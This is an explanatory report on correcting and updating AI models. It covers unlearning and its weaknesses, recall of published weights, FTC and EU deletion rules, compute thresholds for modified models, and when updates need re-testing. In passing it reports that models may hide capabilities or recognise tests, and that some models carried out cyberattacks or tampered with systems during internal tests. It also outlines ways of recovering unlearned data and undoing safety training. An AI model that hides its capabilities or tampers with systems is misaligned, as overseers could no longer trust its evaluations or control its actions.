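Most practical unlearning methods for large language models are approximate. The simplest, gradient ascent, reverses training by adjusting the weights to increase the error on the unwanted examples. Like subtraction, it does not account for what happened after the model learned those examples.

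Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned models on the same four datasets in different orders, then used the same procedure to remove one of them. On an eight-billion-weight Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of the unwanted answers by 14.9 if the model had learned them first, but by only 2.9 if it had learned them last. For simple linear models, they proved that if two models learned the same data in different orders, enough gradient ascent makes them diverge, so they can't both match a model retrained without the removed data. The proof doesn't cover methods that also use the remaining data.

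Recent tests show that a model can appear to have forgotten something it still knows:

- **Rewording:** In *TULIP* (2026), two established methods did much worse when the researchers rephrased the questions. They had mainly suppressed answers to the original wording.
- **Repeated sampling:** *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) cites work that recovered removed knowledge by sampling a model's answers at random instead of always taking its most likely one.
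- **Special decoding:** *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested four common methods on private information. A recovery technique called RIG brought some of it back under most of the training settings.
- **Rounding:** Storing the weights with fewer bits can undo the removal.

Rounding is the most worrying of these because it can happen without an attacker. Suppose the taxi model's weight was 1.62 and unlearning lowered it to 1.58. Rounding to one decimal place turns both values into 1.6. Unlearning methods make small changes to protect the model's other abilities, and rounding erases small changes. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) found that four-bit rounding generally weakened unlearning. TULIP, which withstood rewording and eight-bit rounding, also got worse at four bits.

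Rounding a model's weights to four bits can partly undo unlearning, but the effect varies. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), rounding raised a score for word-for-word memory of news articles from 1.1 to 5.8 but hardly changed the score for books. A developer that publishes a corrected model should therefore test rounded copies too, since other people will make them.

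Exact unlearning avoids these problems, and *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) notes that many researchers consider it the gold standard. But it can't protect the deleted data from someone who kept the old model. The attack in *DRAGD* uses differences between gradients to reconstruct data that a federated system was supposed to unlearn.

### Copies that the developer can't reach

A company that runs its model on its own servers can replace every copy, but once it has published the weights, it can only ask users to replace theirs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the release of weights irreversible and notes that developers can't guarantee users will adopt a fix. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but compressed copies on other accounts and sites survive the removal of the original, as *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found for models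 stripped of their safety training.

Distilled students are even harder to correct, because restoring the teacher's old checkpoint doesn't change the student. The student's owner would have to return to a checkpoint from before the distillation and retrain without the teacher's answers. Deleting only the suspicious answers might not be enough, because a trait can pass through answers that look unrelated to it.

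### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete models as well as data. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces the remedy to the 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, which had improperly collected data from Facebook users. The order in that case covered algorithms that "originated, in whole or in part, from" the data. In 2021, the FTC announced that the photo app Everalbum had to delete the photos of users who had closed their accounts, along with the models and algorithms it had built from users' photos. Everalbum had 90 days to delete the models.

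A 2022 order against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its app Kurbo applied the same rule to children's data (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information*, 2022). *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* reports that the remedy has since widened and that other enforcers and litigants have begun to invoke it.

The FTC's order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid comes closest to a recall. It required the company to delete images from its facial recognition system and any algorithms developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same. The HIPAA Journal reports that Rite Aid had 60 days to identify everyone who had received the images. A company can identify the recipients if it gave files to a few contractors, but not if thousands of strangers downloaded them.

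The phrase "in whole or in part" is broad and clearly covers a fine-tune that a company makes from its own tainted model. It is less clear whether it covers a student model trained on the tainted model's answers but not on the original data. An order also binds the company it names, not everyone who has a copy.

The FTC may now be less willing to use this remedy. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given nearly three million user photos to the facial recognition company Clarifai. The terms in the FTC's announcement bar OkCupid and its affiliate Match from misrepresenting their privacy practices, but don't mention deleting data or models. The same day, Commissioner Mark Meador said that people regard deletion as one of "the more extreme measures" but that it remained an option, according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*.

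Clarifai received 3 million OkCupid user photos in 2014. It later deleted them and said it had also deleted the models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. Nobody outside the company knows how long the models were in use or whether other models were derived from them.

### The European opinion

In the European Union, the question is often whether one company may use a model that another trained unlawfully. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the national data protection authorities, addressed this in Opinion 28/2024. The board says authorities can order a developer to erase the unlawfully used data or, where that isn't possible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model itself. They may consider whether retraining would fix the problem.

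The opinion then considers three cases:

| Case | Effect on later use |
|---|---|
| The model still contains personal data, and its developer uses it | An order to delete the data also stops the developer from using it later; otherwise authorities decide case by case |
| The model still contains personal data, and another company uses it | That company must make its own appropriate check that the developer did not train the model unlawfully |
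| The developer made the model truly anonymous before use | The earlier breach should not affect later use |

In the second case, the check covers where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found a breach. The developer may also have to notify the companies using its model when data must be erased. The third case gives developers a reason to claim that their models are anonymous, but the board says that asserting this isn't enough. The recovery tests can disprove such a claim, because a model was not anonymous if rounding its weights brings back someone's personal details.

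The opinion guides the authorities but doesn't decide individual cases. Britain has its own regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) reports that the ICO has obtained data protection improvements from ten of the largest model developers.

### What a recall notice would have to identify

Neither the FTC's orders nor the European opinion sets out a standard notice for the owners of derived models. A usable one would need at least the following:

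| Entry | Reason |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the affected files, and the dates when each product name referred to them | Customers of a hosted model have no file to check |
| The last clean checkpoint and the first affected one | Models that branched off earlier need no correction |
| The kinds of descendant it covers | Owners of merged models and distilled students may not realise that it concerns them |
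| A test for the fault, with the expected results | Many owners don't know their model's ancestry |
| The hash of a corrected version, and what each owner has to redo | Quantised copies take far less work to correct than fine-tunes |
| Who must act, by when, and whom they should tell | Owners further down may hear of the fault only from the model directly above theirs |

For the kinds of descendant, the definition of derived models in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) would also work outside copyright. It includes distilled students, fine-tunes and merges. The last entry in the table needs the backing of a contract or a law. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) notes that a model card can pass on information but can't allocate responsibility between the original developer and those who build on its work.

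Lineage tests could help the developer find owners whose models have no listed parent. The notice's entry on testing is harder to write when the fault is a backdoor. If the notice includes the trigger, every owner can test for the backdoor, but attackers can use the trigger against any copy that nobody has replaced. The developer could instead test models privately for owners who ask, but it would have to persuade them to hand over models they may want to keep secret.

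## When an update requires a new deployment decision

Correcting a model also updates it, so its developer has to decide whether the old version's test results still apply. Laws and company policies usually settle this with a trigger, a condition that requires someone to test the model again, report on it or approve it.

### Five kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Example | What it catches | What it misses |
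|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Further training used over a third of the original amount | Large training runs, even before they start | Cheap changes, such as a planted backdoor |
| Measured capability | The model passes a hacking test that it used to fail | Dangerous skills, however cheaply the model acquired them | Skills that nobody tests for, or that the model hides |
| Changed behaviour | The model begins to flatter users or misuse its tools | Faults that involve no new skill | Behaviour that appears only with a secret trigger |
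| Changed use | An employer uses a chatbot to screen job applicants | New risks from the same weights | New weights in the same product |
| Elapsed time | Six months have passed since the last full assessment | Slow drift, new attacks and outdated tests | Anything that goes wrong between assessments |

Developers can estimate an update's compute before training begins, but compute is a poor guide to how much a small update will change a model's behavior. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training a trillion-weight model on a million tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. If the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the update used one five-millionth as much compute, yet a fine-tune of that size can undo a model's safety training.

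Capability tests address this more directly, provided the model performs as well as it can. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists several ways its assessment could be wrong. Models might have stronger hidden capabilities or recognise tests more often than the company believes, and their abilities might change suddenly with scale.

A model's behaviour can also prompt a new decision about it, even if its weights haven't changed. In August 2026, Anthropic raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low", according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). The rating covers hazards such as models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions. Anthropic cited recent incidents, including cyberattacks that three of its models had carried out during internal tests.

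### The European one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, roughly the company that develops the model and offers it in the EU under its own name. The Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider too.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the EU AI Act's term for the large-scale risks of the most advanced models. One indication of a significant change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

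If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, a fixed limit applies instead:

| Original model | Limit for the modification |
|---|---|
| Has systemic risk | A third of 10²⁵ operations, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Does not have systemic risk | A third of 10²³ operations, about 3.3 × 10²² |

Modifiers can often estimate a model's training compute from its number of weights and training tokens. A conventional model with a trillion weights, trained on five trillion tokens, took about 6 × 10¹² × 5 × 10¹² = 3 × 10²⁵ operations, so the limit is a third of that, or 10²⁵. A company that couldn't make this estimate would face a limit a third as high. The guidelines also accept estimates that are off by up to 30%, so the true limit in this example could be between 0.7 and 1.3 × 10²⁵.

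The Commission chose a relative limit because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. It also reasoned that an original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. It accepted that few modifications might currently reach the limit. Composer 2 does reach it, and Cursor did not at first name its base model.

A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and the new training data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the guidelines presume that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

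The European Commission's guidelines describe the threshold, a third of the original compute, as indicative and require a case-by-case assessment. A modification below it could therefore count as significant if it greatly improved a model's ability to help build weapons. The Commission's online summary of the guidelines instead says that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed the threshold. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

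The result also depends on which compute counts. When a developer estimates a systemic-risk model's training compute, it includes the compute used to generate private training data, even data it later discards, but not the compute used to train a teacher model. A company could therefore gain a lot by distilling a powerful teacher while its counted compute stays low.

Merging raises a similar problem, because averaging two sets of weights takes almost no computation. The guidelines count the compute used to train the weights being merged toward the new model's total, but don't specify whether that compute also counts as part of the modification.

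### Five fine-tunes below the limit

Suppose the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and another company fine-tunes it five times in succession, using 3 × 10²⁴ operations each time. The limit is 10²⁵ operations.

| Fine-tune | Operations used | Running total | Total above the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 × 10²⁵ | 0.3 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Second | 0.3 × 10²⁵ | 0.6 × 10²⁵ | No |
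| Third | 0.3 × 10²⁵ | 0.9 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Fourth | 0.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Fifth | 0.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

No single fine-tune comes close to the limit, but together they use half as much compute as the original training. The guidelines don't say whether to add up the compute from separate fine-tunes. The law firm Orrick points out this gap in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) and advises companies to keep a running total, partly because the guidelines elsewhere emphasise a model's whole lifecycle and its cumulative compute.

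The wording can support counting fine-tunes either separately or together. The test refers to "the modification", which suggests one at a time, but the annex defines the training compute of a systemic-risk model as a cumulative amount. When one company does all the fine-tuning, adding up the compute makes more sense, because otherwise the company could avoid the rule by dividing one long training run into five.

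The question is harder if five companies each do one fine-tune. The fifth company starts from a model trained with 4.2 × 10²⁵ operations and adds only 7% to that. If regulators add up the compute from all the fine-tunes, the fourth company becomes the provider because of training by three others that it may know nothing about. If they don't, nobody becomes the provider of a model with 50% more training compute than the original. Lineage records that included the compute for each step would at least let the fourth company see the total.

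### When the original provider keeps training

If the original provider did the same five fine-tunes, the result would never count as a new model under the guidelines. They define a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pre-training run and including everything the provider later does to it, before or after release. An update like the one OpenAI withdrew from GPT-4o is therefore a change to the same model.

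An earlier draft would also have applied a one-third test to changes by the original developer, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the two versions, confirms that the final test covers only downstream companies.

The original provider must still keep its documentation up to date. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must also keep assessing that risk, with more thorough checks before important decisions. Any further training it does on the model counts towards the 10²⁵ operations at which the Act presumes systemic risk. For example, if a model took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train and its provider adds 3 × 10²⁴, the total reaches 1.2 × 10²⁵ and the provider must notify the Commission. The model is legally still the same one, but its provider now has stricter duties.

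### Who is the provider of a shared model

When several organisations develop a model for a consortium, the European Commission usually treats the consortium's coordinator as the provider, though the consortium itself can be the provider. Covenant AI coordinated the Covenant-72B run and released the model, so it would probably be the provider if the rules apply. The run used about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, enough for the model to count as general-purpose but far below the threshold for systemic risk. A fully peer-to-peer run would have no coordinator, so regulators would have to decide whether its participants formed a collaborative that could be the provider.

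Many companies let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without giving them the weights. The guidelines say that who controls the weights may also be an important factor in deciding who made the modification.

A company can even become a provider without changing the model. If the original developer clearly excludes the EU market, another company that builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes the provider.

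Below the one-third limit, it is less clear who has to keep the documentation accurate. Orrick infers that the duty generally stays with the original provider, with a possible exception when a company sells the modified model under its own name. The original provider may know nothing about the fine-tune, and the Act doesn't require the modifier to tell them, so Orrick recommends contracts that require notice of changes and allow audits.

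Such contracts work for commercial models but can conflict with open licences. The Act exempts some open models from its documentation duties only if anyone may freely use, modify and redistribute them. A developer who insists on approving every fine-tune could lose the exemption.

### Safety reports and planned changes in the EU

Providers of models with systemic risk can demonstrate compliance by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. The code requires them to write a safety report for each model and to update the report when they have reason to think their original argument for accepting the risks no longer holds. These reasons can include further training, new tools, a new kind of use, serious incidents and better testing methods.

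If the provider deliberately changes a model in a way that requires a new report, it must finish the assessment before releasing the change. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, unless an exception applies, such as when the model's relevant properties haven't changed. Because the code has several triggers, the provider can't rely on low compute alone to avoid a new assessment.

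The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide whom to hire. These systems need a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before they go on sale. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

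The provider of a system that continues to learn after release can describe future changes in advance. If the first assessment and the technical documentation cover those changes, making them doesn't count as a substantial modification. For instance, the plan for a hiring system might include retraining it every month on new job descriptions, within stated accuracy limits. Using the system to decide who should be dismissed would fall outside that plan.

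These rules do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

### Approving a range of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves planned changes to AI in medical devices. A manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. The plan has three parts:

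1. A description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A protocol for making and testing them, including what data it will use and what results the new version must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will manage those risks.

Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make changes that follow it without applying again for each one. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new application.

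Suppose a program finds strokes on brain scans. Its plan allows retraining every three months, provided the new version still finds at least 92% of strokes and wrongly flags at most 10% of healthy patients. A version that finds 94% and flags 8% can go to hospitals, but one that finds 96% and flags 13% can't, even if some doctors would prefer it. A version that also looks for tumours needs a new application.

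Repeated testing can weaken even this safeguard. If each unacceptable version has a 5% chance of passing by luck and the manufacturer tries 20, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, assuming independent tests. A good protocol therefore limits how often the manufacturer can try again and reserves some test scans that developers never see.

A plan of this kind suits a device with one purpose and a clear measure of success. It would be much harder to write one for a general chatbot, whose users ask about subjects as different as tax and grief. A chatbot's developer could plan for a fall in accuracy and still have no test for flattery, which OpenAI also lacked when it tested its GPT-4o update. But the same developer could use a plan for narrow, frequent changes, such as updates to a spam filter.

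### California and New York

California's SB 53 covers frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total explicitly includes operations from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

In the example of five fine-tunes, the original run and the fine-tunes total 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations, so SB 53 doesn't apply. If the original run had taken 9 × 10²⁵ and its own developer had done the fine-tuning, the fourth fine-tune would have brought the total to 1.02 × 10²⁶ and made the result a frontier model. An outside company that adds a small fine-tune to a frontier model is probably not covered, because the law defines a frontier developer partly by the computing power "the person has used".

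A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The transparency report requirement is already in effect, according to the National Law Review.

The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it decides when a modification is big enough to require a new report. Developers can then adapt the definition to new training methods, but this also means they decide when they have to write a report. Once a developer publishes its framework, the law requires the developer to follow it.

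SB 53 counts only release to third parties as deployment, so a company could use a modified model internally for months without publishing a transparency report. Large developers must instead send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

New York's law is very similar. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same 10²⁶ threshold, counts later training toward it in the same way, and requires a report on substantially modified models. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* gives the law's effective date as 1 January 2027, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers must register by then.

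The two laws differ mainly in enforcement and reporting:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining, or having good reason to believe, that it happened |
| Filing about the company | None in the frontier model rules described here | Renewal every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially |
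| Who explains "substantially modified" | The large developer, in its framework | The large developer, in its framework |

In New York, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. John Bailey compares all three laws in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) and supports mandatory transparency as a starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That pace of change is a good reason to keep the definition of a substantial modification flexible, but the rules could still set a fixed upper limit on untested changes.

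### When the companies test again

The leading companies once published numerical triggers based on effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as more computation. If a company doubles its computation and the efficiency of its methods, effective compute rises fourfold. Later versions of their frameworks rely more on judgement or regular reports.

| Company | Earlier trigger | Later approach |
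|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024: four times the effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements | February 2026: Risk Reports every three to six months |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: aimed to test at every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress | September 2025: safety reviews before external release once a model reaches a critical capability level, and before some large-scale internal uses |
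| OpenAI | December 2023: every doubling of effective compute | April 2025: new frontier models, and significant changes in how an existing model is offered that make its earlier safety reports inapplicable |

OpenAI's later approach can apply even if the weights stay the same, for example when the company releases them publicly or starts letting customers fine-tune the model. A rule based on compute would cover neither change. But outsiders can check a sixfold increase more easily than a judgement that an old report no longer applies.

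A model can need a new deployment decision even if it hasn't changed, because the company can change its thresholds between tests. Anthropic (2023) first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and introduced versions 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4 within ten weeks in 2026, with the latest taking effect on 8 July. Anthropic's August report describes new thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for help with biological and chemical weapons, as well as changes to the dates that Risk Reports cover.

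The same report covers a review before internal deployment and assesses an unreleased system called Model 2. SC Media reports that Anthropic's staff already used this model heavily, including to write software and automate engineering work. Waiting until public release to assess it would have missed the period when the model was already affecting the company's own systems.

In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. The scope of such a pause depends on what counts as a new model. If further training of an existing model never counted, a company could keep adding capabilities under the old name.

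### The argument for continuous monitoring

On 9 June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof that it says supports a "continuous-monitor-and-update" approach to AI security. According to NIST (2026), the proof extends the logic of Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that any consistent set of mathematical rules powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

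A standard argument from computer science illustrates how such reasoning can apply to safety. Suppose someone claims to have a checker that correctly labels every program safe or unsafe. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, does something harmful if the checker labels it safe, and does nothing if the checker labels it unsafe. The checker is wrong either way, so no perfect checker can exist.

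Results of this kind are a reason not to treat a successful test before release as a permanent guarantee. Tests can still be useful, since a checker that fails on contrived programs can catch most real faults. The results also don't establish how often a developer should test. Developers have practical reasons to monitor a model after release as well, because users try things that testers didn't and attackers invent new methods.

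Monitoring finds a fault only after the model is in use, and a developer who has released the weights may not see how people use them. Updating the model creates a new version, which needs some testing of its own.

### Whether to test every update

The best argument for testing every update is that small losses add up. Suppose a safety test can reliably detect a drop of one percentage point, and each update lowers the score by 0.2 points. If the developer compares each version only with the previous one, 50 updates could all pass while the score falls by ten points. If the developer instead compares each version with the last fully assessed one, the test can detect the loss at the fifth update, when the total drop reaches one point. The developer can do this with little extra work by keeping one tested checkpoint as a fixed reference.

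Detecting rare faults takes far more testing than detecting common ones. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, a developer needs about 30,000 independent attempts without a failure. If Cursor released five versions of Composer in a day, testing them all to this standard would take 150,000 attempts for a single kind of fault. Computers can run many of these automatically, but experts looking for unfamiliar problems can't start again several times a day.

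Heavy reporting requirements may also discourage useful changes. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, argues that requiring a new EU transparency form for every minor fine-tune could discourage safety improvements and expose sensitive information. It also objects that outside modifiers below the threshold wouldn't face the same requirement. The submission is weak evidence of the actual burden, because it advocates lighter rules and because updating a form takes much less work than a full safety test. Its objection to unequal treatment is fair, though, since the same fine-tune carries the same risks whoever does it.

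Delay matters most when an update fixes a fault that is already causing harm. Suppose a fault leads to 100 harmful answers a day and a full assessment takes 14 days, so waiting allows 1,400 harmful answers. Suppose also that a fix released after brief tests has a 5% chance of containing a new fault that causes 1,000 harmful answers a day. Monitoring would find the new fault in two days, and the developer could then restore the old version. The expected harm from the new fault is 0.05 × 2 × 1,000 = 100 harmful answers, so releasing the fix quickly is much better.

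This conclusion holds only if the developer can withdraw the fix. If the developer publishes the new weights and people keep using the faulty version for 60 days, the expected harm is 0.05 × 60 × 1,000 = 3,000 harmful answers, and waiting is better. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that rules should let developers make quick fixes on their own servers and run full tests afterwards, and should require more testing before a release that nobody can recall.

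California's rule allows quick fixes because developers can publish the transparency report at the same time as the modified model. The EU code is stricter about deliberate changes that undermine an earlier safety report, but a narrow security fix may not undermine it. Restoring a previously tested checkpoint should usually need even less testing, although the developer still has to check that it works with the current system prompt, tools and filters.
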